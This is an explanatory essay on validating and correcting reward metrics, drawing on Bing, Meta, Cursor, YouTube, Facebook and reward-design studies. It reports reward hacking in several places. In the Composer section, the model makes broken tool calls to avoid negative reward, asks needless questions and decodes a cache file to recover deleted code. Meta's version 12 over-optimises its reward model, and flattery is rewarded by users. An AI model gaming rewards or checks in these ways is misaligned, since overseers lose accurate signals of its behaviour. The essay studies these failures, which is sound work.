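A company that has run many A/B tests can reuse them to check a metric. If the metric rose in experiments that helped users and fell in those that harmed them, it probably measures something worthwhile. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing did this.

Bing's analysts collected experiments they considered informative, including changes to different parts of the product, tests run only to study users, releases with known bugs, and cases where the existing metrics seemed wrong. They labelled each experiment positive or negative based on whether it had improved users' experience.

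To label each experiment, the person who ran it reviewed it with a panel of specialists in analysing experiments, considering user studies and feedback as well as the metrics. Dmitriev and Wu call this process slow and expensive. Launch decisions would have been easier to collect but poor labels, because Bing never meant to launch some experiments, replaced good early versions with better ones, and launched other changes only as steps towards something bigger. Labels copied from the existing metrics would also have been poor, since a new metric could then score well by repeating the old ones' mistakes.

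With the labels in place, a program can score any metric. For each experiment it computes a test statistic t, the measured change in the metric divided by its standard error, so that a value far from zero is unlikely to be luck. For N experiments, the two main scores are

sensitivity = (|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |t_N|) / N

label agreement = [w₁ × max(A, D) − w₂ × min(A, D)] / N

A is the number of experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, up for a positive experiment or down for a negative one. D is the number in which it moved significantly the other way. The formula takes the larger of A and D because lower is better for some metrics, such as page load time. The labels therefore also determine which direction counts as good. The analyst chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1.

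That choice can change which metric scores higher. Suppose the support company has 100 labelled changes to its agent. The count of settled conversations moved significantly in 40 of them, agreeing with the label in 34 and disagreeing in 6. Retention moved significantly in only 20, but agreed with the label every time. If only agreements count (w₁ = 1), settled conversations score 34% and retention scores 20%. If disagreements weigh four times as much as agreements (w₁ = 0.2), settled conversations score 2% and retention scores 4%. Retention scores higher whenever w₁ is below 0.3.

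Bing mostly counted only agreements. Dmitriev and Wu explain that disagreements usually had known causes and that other metrics alerted the analyst to them. Counting only agreements is reasonable when an analyst looks at many metrics before deciding, but risky when choosing a reward. If settled conversations rose in an experiment that left customers worse off, training may raise them in the same way, with no analyst reviewing each step. Counting only agreements also favours metrics that move often, for whatever reason. A metric that moved significantly in 80 experiments and matched the label in 40 of them by chance would score 40%, more than either of the company's candidates.

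Some of the results at Bing contradicted reasonable expectations. Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user agreed least with the labels, even though Bing had made it a key part of its criterion after the faulty release. It rarely changed, because people need a fairly constant number of searches and an increase means winning some of them from another search engine. Among the simple metrics, the click rate on ordinary web results agreed best. Clicks on advertisements agreed with the labels better when a decrease was counted as an improvement, since changes that raised them typically made Bing worse for users.

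A collection of labelled experiments can also show which details of a metric's definition matter. Bing had measured users' effort by the time until their first click. When its analysts instead measured the time until the first click after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, agreement with the labels tripled. In the few experiments where the two metrics moved in opposite directions, the new metric matched the label. But changing the 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made almost no difference to any of five metrics across more than 100 experiments.

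Dmitriev and Wu acknowledge that choosing "interesting" experiments biases the collection, and they advise analysts to repeat their tests on a random sample of recent experiments. Because that sample is unlabeled, it can only confirm that a metric moves, not that it moves in the right direction. So the method can establish that a metric agrees with a panel's view of what helped users, on changes the company has already tried. The panel had far better evidence than a rater with three minutes, but its members still had to judge what a good search experience is.

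Some companies derive the labels from their main metric. In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) describe a collection of A/B tests that staff at ShareChat, a short-video company, labelled by hand. The staff typically labelled a version as better because it had significantly improved a guardrail or the north star metric, the long-term quantity the company wants to raise. The researchers then counted how often other metrics falsely showed a difference between identical versions, missed a real difference, or moved significantly in the wrong direction. Daily active users, the number of people who engage and time spent never moved significantly in the wrong direction, and using all three together reduced missed differences by 35%. This is good evidence that the three metrics follow ShareChat's north star, but because the labels came from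 the company's own metrics, it is no evidence that spending more time on short videos is good for viewers.

### Predicting the north star

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) call hand-labelling experiments reasonable but hard to scale, and instead compare proxies directly with the north star metric. For more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, they checked whether early changes in 70 metrics matched the north star's change in the final week. Metrics that moved more readily tended to match it less well. Their method finds combinations of metrics that can't be made to move more readily without matching the north star less well, or the reverse, but someone still has to choose among them.

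Even a company with records of millions of users needs past experiments to check a metric, because experiments can show what happens when the company changes something, and correlations between users don't. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of using clicks as a proxy for purchases. People who click a lot also buy a lot, but a company that makes its headlines more misleading may get more clicks and fewer purchases. The correlation between crashes and retention at Office 365 has the same limitation.

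Even across experiments, the correlation between users can creep back in. When a company assigns users to two groups at random, one group will by luck contain slightly more heavy users. Both clicks and purchases will then be higher in that group, even if the change being tested did nothing. Bibaut and colleagues express this in terms of covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For experiments with n users in two equal groups,

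covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance between users

Suppose the true effects have a covariance of −1, so changes that raise clicks usually lower purchases. If the last term is +3, the measured covariance is +2, and clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the last term falls to +0.3, and the measured covariance is −0.7, which has the right sign. Running more experiments of the original size would not fix this, because each would have the same bias.

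Bibaut and colleagues examined effects on a short-term and a long-term metric in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the apparent link between the two metrics was about 50% stronger than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling noise shared by the two metrics removed about 63% of the bias in the median case.

A recent result complicates this advice. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) used 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando to study how to rank 69 candidate proxies. A proxy's correlation with the north star across customers was useful for this. It ranked the proxies in much the same order as a separate measure of how well their effects followed the north star's, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical orders. For the separate measure, Provenzano split the customers in each experiment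 into two halves and took the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the north star from the other, so that the same chance variation would not affect both.

Subtracting the shared luck can make the ranking of proxies worse if that luck is informative about which proxy is better. In Provenzano's example, the true covariance with the north star is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B. The shared luck adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the measured values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the luck exactly recovers the true values but shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as before. A correlation across customers can therefore help to shortlist proxies, but Provenzano stresses that it can't show that raising a proxy will raise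 the north star.

Even a large archive of experiments may contain little information, as Zalando's did. Its north star was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. About 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit reflected real differences between experiments, and the rest was noise. A few experiments also dominated the estimates, so for the median proxy the 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally informative ones. Provenzano points out that companies need the north star to check a proxy, even though they use the proxy because the north star is slow and noisy.

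Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the strength of the link and the noise in a single score:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. Noise is the sampling variance of the proxy's measured effect, which falls as an experiment gets larger, and spread is how much the proxy's true effects vary between experiments. Suppose one proxy has r = 0.8 and a noise-to-spread ratio of 1.5, and another has r = 0.6 and a ratio of 0.1. The second has the higher quality, 0.57 against 0.51, despite its lower correlation. If the experiments have four times as many users, both ratios fall to a quarter, and the first proxy has the higher quality, 0.68 against 0.59. The best proxy therefore depends partly on the size of the experiment.

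The researchers applied this to 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google. Domain experts had chosen three metrics they believed were relevant to users' long-term satisfaction. One of them, which Tripuraneni and colleagues call intuitively reasonable, had a quality of only 0.03 on experiments held back for testing, while the best combination reached 0.30. The researchers could use the data to correct the experts' choice of proxy, but the calculation required the long-term metric as an input.

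### Blending the two

When a company can measure both a proxy and the north star in the same experiment, it doesn't have to choose between them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives a formula for combining them:

blend = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star)

The company launches a change if the blend is significantly above zero, and the best a is the one that gives the north star the largest expected gain from these launches. For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately

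(a, 1 − a) ∝ [Σ + (1 + z²)(2Ω/n)]⁻¹ Γ

where ∝ means that the company rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σ | How the true effects on the two metrics vary, separately and together, across experiments |
| Γ | How the true effects on each metric vary with those on the north star |
| Ω | How the two metrics vary, separately and together, among users |
| n | Number of users in each group |
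| z | How many standard errors above zero the blend must be for a launch |

The part with Ω penalises noisy metrics. It shrinks as experiments grow, and in an infinitely large experiment all the weight would go to the north star. The values that Chou uses for simulations show how much each ingredient matters:

| Situation | Weight on the proxy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 users per group, true effects correlated at 0.8, false-alarm rate of 5% | 37% |
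| The same with 1,000 users per group | 93% |
| The same with 20,000 users per group | 11% |
| 5,000 users, but true effects correlated at 0.4 | 9% |
| 5,000 users, but a false-alarm rate of 1% | 54% |

A stricter test raises the proxy's weight because only a precise metric can pass it often. The percentages also depend on the units of each metric. In these simulations, effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as effects on the north star, so even at 11% the proxy influences the blend slightly more than the north star does.

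Chou applied the method to 15 tests at Netflix, with plays as the north star metric and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the versions tested had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. At the median size of five million users per group, the formula gave clicks 52% of the weight and plays 48%. Below about two million users it gave clicks all the weight, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90%. At every size in the data, the weighted blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone.

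The simulations also point to a risk in training on a proxy alone. Chou looked at changes that had no effect on the north star. Unless the proxy was perfect, a company that relied on it launched these useless changes more often as its experiments grew. This happened because more users made it easier to detect movements in the proxy that were unrelated to the north star.

A proxy's estimated value also depends on which customers the data come from. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* scores a proxy by how much the north star would have gained if the company had launched every past change that appeared to raise the proxy. But luck that makes a change look good on the proxy can also make it look good on the north star among the same customers. Provenzano tested how well a standard ranking of proxies predicted their gains in the north star in other experiments. The correlation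 was 0.25 when the data for choosing changes and the data for measuring gains came from different customers, but 0.56 when both came from the same customers.

All these methods also assume that the future will resemble the past. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists the conditions under which a company can use a relation found in earlier users to predict the outcomes of a new experiment. The users and their early behaviour must be comparable, the relation between early behaviour and the final outcome must be stable, and the changes being tested must be similar, with similar effects on the proxy. Training can easily break the last two conditions. Fewer repeat messages may have gone with higher retention in the past, but that relation no longer holds once the support agent has learned to prevent repeat messages by confusing customers.

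These statistics show whether and how strongly a proxy has moved with the north star, and how far to trust it in an experiment of a given size, but not whether the north star is worth pursuing. A good proxy here just means one that predicts the north star. The north stars in these studies are often proxies themselves. Netflix values plays partly because they are more closely tied to long-term engagement than clicks are, and Zalando's profit figure covers only the experiment and the next four weeks. If the hospital in the earlier example had chosen medical cost as its north star, the best predictors of cost would have scored highly under these methods.

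### Annotators and live tests at Meta

A company can also keep people judging individual answers and use the outcome to check their work. Meta did this with the AI characters that people chat with for entertainment and company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues set out to raise two measures of engagement:

breadth = average, over all users, of the share of days on which the user engaged

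depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

Breadth (the share of user-days with a chat) and depth (the average number of messages per person who chats) would each be a poor target alone. Suppose one of four users chats every day for a week and sends 60 messages, another chats on three days and sends 12, and two never chat. Breadth is 36% and depth is 36 messages. If one of the inactive users tries a character once and sends three messages, breadth rises to 39% but depth falls to 25, because the newcomer lowers the average. If the occasional user leaves instead, depth rises to 60 although the characters have lost half their audience.

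Engagement happens after a reply, so Meta's engineers could not adjust the model directly to increase it. They hired trained annotators to read conversations or chat with the characters, and to choose the more engaging of two replies. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the main reward. The engineers then compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

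Meta made 15 versions in this way, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. For the first seven, which came before the public launch in July 2024, the evidence was mostly the annotators' preferences. They preferred version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons, and version 7 to GPT-4o in 46.2%. Small live tests of versions 2, 3 and 4 also showed gains in engagement, though some were within the margin of error. After the launch, every version had live tests. The last two columns below show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, first on conversations with users and then on conversations with internal testers.

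| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model's preference, users | Reward model's preference, testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
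| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures. That count is slightly generous because it includes version 8, whose breadth fell, though within the margin of error. Still, the annotators' judgments clearly helped Meta raise engagement.

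Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored it higher than any other version on users' conversations, yet breadth hardly moved and depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had over-optimised the reward model, pushing the characters towards replies that it could not score reliably. They treat a very high score as a warning sign, and decided that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

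The evidence for the 65% ceiling is thin. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed under it, but their own figures put version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, at 68.1% on users' conversations. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The gap between the two reward-model columns distinguishes the failed version more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other. Meta now monitors this gap too, but with only one failure, nobody can say which warning is more reliable.

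The A/B test caught the problem because it measured engagement directly, without relying on the reward model, but it could not have shown whether engagement was a good goal.

### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Meta had millions of user reactions and considered using them as the reward. Its engineers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made such predictions unsuitable to optimise directly.

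Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so a model that predicts reactions favours a long answer over a useful question. As in Meta's study of Love reactions, users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, which rewards warm goodbyes and flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model can predict reactions from the type of use alone, regardless of the reply's quality. The predictions also depend too much on the user's mood in earlier messages, so a poor reply can get credit for goodwill that earlier, better replies earned.

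After version 12, Meta used these predictions only as extra scores for choosing the best of several candidate replies to train on, which limits how strongly training can optimize for them.

The annotators' judgments also had weaknesses. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Where all three agreed, trained reward models predicted their choice 71% to 73% of the time, compared with about 67% for untrained ones. When the test used the choice of one randomly selected annotator, training made almost no difference, and the models were right only about 60% of the time. Reward models also did little better than chance on new batches of live chats until Meta added those batches to the training data. Meta therefore needed a continuing supply of human judgments, even though it had an outcome to check them against.

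### Whether engagement was the right goal

Meta also required each version to pass safety checks before release and tracked needless refusals, preachy replies and failures to stay in character. By one measure, the characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. These checks can stop a version that is unsafe or annoying, but the procedure doesn't test whether people benefit from chatting with the characters more.

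In version 10, characters began sending unrequested pictures, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature as the main reason for a 2.1% gain in breadth. Breadth would rise whether users enjoyed the pictures or only came back out of habit. Seven days is also a short time to learn how a chat character affects someone's life.

Meta checks the reward model's scores against annotators' choices, and uses an A/B test to check those choices against engagement. It doesn't check engagement itself, which it chose as the goal before the process began. Bing's panel could question the usual metrics, since it could call a change bad for users even when they had risen. Meta could similarly ask people who have read the conversations and interviewed users which versions left users better off, then see whether engagement breadth and depth agree with their answers. But a panellist who regards the characters as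 harmless fun and one who worries about isolation might label the same version differently. An experiment could measure whether users became lonelier, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh loneliness against enjoyment.

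## Finding and correcting a metric's faults during training

Past experiments can test a metric only on changes that a company has already tried. Training produces new behaviour, so some faults appear only after a model has learned to exploit them. Developers then revise the metric and train again, often many times. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward.

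### The loop and the people in it

Programs can now do much of this work, but every step leaves something to a person:

| Step | What a program can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Run the training | Supply the first metric, or the goal behind it |
| Observe | Record the reward and other quantities | Choose the other quantities and read samples of the behaviour |
| Notice something unwanted | Flag sudden changes and known kinds of cheating | Recognise problems that no alarm covers |
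| Decide whether it is a fault | Count how often it happens | Judge whether it is bad |
| Change the metric | Propose and code new versions | Accept or reject what the change will cost |
| Train again | Repeat the steps above | Decide when to stop |

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests automated reward design on 21 simulated robot tasks. In most of the methods it compares, a language model writes eight rewards as code, a program trains a policy on each, and the most successful reward becomes the starting point for the next round. Trying many rewards helps because they can differ greatly in quality. On one button-pressing task, the best of the first eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

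The results looked worse when two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of the behaviour. Nine of the 67 walking and crawling policies had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

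Some methods use a model that interprets images to judge the behaviour. In this study, such a judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people noticed the problem only when they inspected the clips. Adding an automatic judge therefore doesn't remove the need to check what the judge can see. The study used two raters and a set of robot simulations, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

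### Two hacks in Composer

Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming jobs, edits files and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current version, converts the reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

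Cursor keeps most of the reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad". In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains, although the first two would be weaker evidence if training rewarded the same signals. The five-hour cycle also does not apply to every version. In the Cursor forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), someone apparently on Cursor's staff explains that Composer 2 stays the same from day to day.

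The first hack involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

To see why this increased reward, suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts rarer but doesn't discourage broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt becomes the better choice. Jackson and colleagues don't report how they discovered the problem.

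The second hack was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid losing points by asking a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to edit less eagerly, so the first drop in edits could have been an improvement. But the reward never favoured an edit over another question, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

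The new formula hasn't been published, but it could penalize questions. With the reward values from Cursor's Tab model, a penalty of 0.1 for each question would lower the threshold for making an edit from 25% to 15%. Someone would still have to set the penalty by judging how annoying a question is.

Composer's developers have had to make similar decisions about style. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), they monitor training for unexpected habits and occasionally add rewards to correct them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it ignored every tool except the terminal. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, by Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that another company, Cognition, noticed overthinking and excessive self-checking in a coding model during training. The model's score on a coding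 benchmark had also improved, so the score alone would have given no reason to intervene.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and object when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Jackson and colleagues say that raising the reward makes the model better if the reward truly captures what users want. Their argument depends on that condition, and reward hacking happens when it fails.

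Cursor's two examples give the argument little support. Its staff found the excess of questions through monitoring, and Cursor doesn't credit users with finding either hack. Someone whose request ended in a broken tool call was probably annoyed, but Cursor discarded that example, along with any evidence of the annoyance.

The argument works well for faults that users notice quickly and react to in a way the company measures. If an edit stops a program from running, the user will probably undo it or complain. Composer usually gets such feedback within an hour, and the company can correct the fault the same day. Simulations provide this feedback less directly because users are harder to simulate than computers.

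A bug that appears three weeks later is much harder to catch this way. By then, a five-hour cycle could have produced about a hundred newer versions. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That will help with faults visible at the end of the job, but not with a security hole that nobody finds for a year. The user may also never have to deal with a fault, for instance if a colleague maintains the confusing code.

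Users may reward a fault, as they did when GPT-4o flattered them. Those who dislike a model most may also leave. If a bad update drives away the most demanding tenth of users, average satisfaction among the rest could rise. Cassano points out that people don't use a bad model and so give no feedback on it, which is why Cursor trains Composer in simulations before it learns from users.

Some complaints never enter the measured signal. The user who started the forum thread wrote that Composer 2 was going in circles and blamed constant retraining. The reply rejected that explanation but confirmed real problems in the session, including empty responses and stray non-English characters. Like any bug report, the complaint needed someone to read it and find the cause.

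Developers can look for hacks without waiting for users to find them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this with AI agents that monitor training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, describes an agent that searches training tasks for weaknesses beforehand. The agent found many that the developers had not seen.

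These tools can detect much of the cheating, but people first have to define it. The MiMo team counts it as a hack when the model finds a published fix online and copies it. A programmer at work would often be right to do that, but it is a fault here because the task was supposed to teach the model to work out the repair.

### YouTube: from views to watch time to satisfaction

Companies revised the metrics of recommendation systems long before they trained language models on outcomes. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the system used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, and the team at first considered this a success, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

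The team changed its mind after studying viewers and finding that they were switching from one video to the next instead of finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a boxing match would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. After several such videos, the viewer would be frustrated, but the system would have counted every click as a success. Bing's faulty release had raised the number of queries in much the same way.

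On March 15, 2012, about a year after Goodrow arrived, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Some creators called to complain, including one who had quit a job to make videos. But the number of visitors held steady and watch time grew. YouTube's search engine began using watch time too in October, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported.

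The team had good evidence that clicks were a poor measure, but its case for watch time included a new assumption. In a post that September, YouTube wrote that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The post added that longer viewing created more opportunities for revenue, so the company also had a financial reason to prefer watch time.

In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow acknowledged the problem with the assumption, recalling that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would give, and YouTube holds back some real answers to test the predictions. Goodrow doesn't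 say when the surveys began, so we can't tell from his account how long this second correction took.

This makes YouTube's method similar to RLHF, which outcome metrics were supposed to replace. But the viewers have one advantage over many raters because they judge a video after watching it.

Satisfaction also has faults that a survey of viewers can't correct. Goodrow writes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. The company therefore asks trained evaluators to assess whether videos are accurate or potentially harmful, and uses experts such as doctors for medical topics. Another model imitates their decisions across the site, and these decisions can override clicks, watch time and satisfaction.

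How much harm watch time did is still disputed. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) cites the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot, who argues that the metric favoured conspiracy theories because viewers who distrust other media keep watching. Goodrow replies that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* found that 71% of volunteers' reports of regretted videos were about videos YouTube had recommended. But Thomas puts recommendations at 70% of all viewing time, so the 71% figure alone doesn't show that recommended videos are worse than others.

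### Facebook's points for interaction

In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and sharing less on Facebook, so the company decided to rank posts in its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave its data scientists little more than a month to work out the formula. Metz describes the process from internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts the people who wrote them would write.

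In the resulting formula, a like earned 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned 5, and a comment with about five or more different words earned 30. A multiplier reduced the points when the people weren't close, for example to 30% of their value between strangers. Before that reduction, twenty such comments in a quarrel earned as many points as 600 likes. The surveys had compared comments with likes and friends with acquaintances, but the formula gave a cruel comment as many points as a kind one.

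Facebook announced the change in January 2018, and most of its usual metrics improved, including the number of people who used the site each day. But Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that the company's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found many who thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that divisive posts were spreading while its other work struggled. BuzzFeed was not a neutral party, since it depended on Facebook for traffic. In November, however, a Facebook researcher found that negative comments were associated with more clicks on BuzzFeed's links, and then found the same pattern at 13 other publishers and sites.

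By April 2019, political parties in several European countries had told Facebook that they were posting more negative material because of the change. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The parties might have exaggerated Facebook's influence, and a company spokesman argued that political divisions had been growing for decades. Still, user surveys, internal data and the parties' accounts of their own tactics all pointed to the same fault.

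That month, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of sharing. Facebook made a related change in spring 2020, more than two years after the launch, but mainly for political and health information. When staff proposed extending it, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to a test, but a memo summarised his condition as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

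This condition meant that a fall in MSI, the disputed metric, could block a change intended to correct it. The change was meant to stop rewarding some interactions that MSI counted, so a fall could have been a sign that it worked. YouTube's team, by contrast, had decided that views were a poor measure before making a change that cut them by 20%.

Facebook corrected the angry reaction's weight in stages, first lowering it to 1.5 and then announcing in September 2020 that it would fall to zero. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research had linked posts that drew many angry reactions to misinformation and other harmful content, and surveys showed that users disliked getting such reactions. At least one employee had seen the risk early. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a warning that the extra points for reactions could favour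 controversial posts over agreeable ones. In this case, the correction was late more because Facebook was slow to act on the warning than because nobody foresaw the fault.

Even an agreed correction can fail. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post it considered harmful, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

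### Records, stopping rules and blind reviewers

We know why Facebook made many of these choices because its staff wrote the reasons down. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal notes on planned changes to MSI, user surveys and filtering spam from the metric. In a July 2020 proposal, staff recorded that they had asked the communications department which weight for angry reactions, 0 or 0.5, would be "more externally defendable".

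A company training an agent should keep a similar record, with a dated entry for every change to the metric. For the support company, one might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | May 4: wait 30 days instead of 7 before counting a conversation as settled |
| Reason | The agent promises refunds that never arrive |
| Evidence | Staff found 31 such promises in 200 settled conversations |
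| Who decided | The head of support; an engineer objected that training would slow down |
| Expected effect | The settlement rate falls by about 3 percentage points |
| When to reconsider | After two months, or if the false promises continue |

Writing down the expected effect matters because a better metric often gives a worse number at first. Without that note, a new manager might see the lower settlement rate in June and restore the old rule.

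Recording changes that achieved nothing also helps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* logs 24 attempts to improve its procedure, with the change and result for each. One added step, meant to reject bad rewards before training, rejected none of roughly 600 and was removed.

People at the company will also have to choose when to pause training or abandon the metric, and they should do so before they have a good result to defend. They could pause training if the agent's rate of clarifying questions rises by half, which would catch a fault like Composer's before the agent stopped giving answers. They could abandon the metric if staff find that more than one in ten "settled" customers received false information. Both rules should apply even if the reward is still rising, and a fall in the old metric shouldn't be enough to block a correction.

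Finally, some of the people who review the agent's behaviour shouldn't know how it scored. The raters of the robot clips saw only the video and a description of the task, and didn't know which method had produced the policy, so a high score could not influence their ratings. But they had co-written the study and knew its purpose, so outside reviewers would have been better.

Reviewers who can't see the score still need enough evidence to judge the outcome. The robot raters agreed fairly well with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but only weakly on the care tasks, at 0.36. Video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. Someone who reviews the support agent's conversations needs the refund rules and the customer's account history, or they will mistake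 a false promise for good service.

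## How well experts design reward functions in experiments

When a company such as Facebook gets a metric wrong, outsiders can't easily judge its designers' skill, because nobody knows what the best metric would have been. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving designers a task so small that the right answer is known in advance, then checking the rewards they write.

### An agent that has to eat and drink

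In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a game called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid, four squares by four for most participants, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. On each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, goes to drink, and returns to the food.

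Participants set a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They could easily have written a correct reward function by copying the task metric, which gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that function. Yet 97% of participants added hints, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. Researchers call this reward shaping, and designers use it to speed up learning when success is rare.

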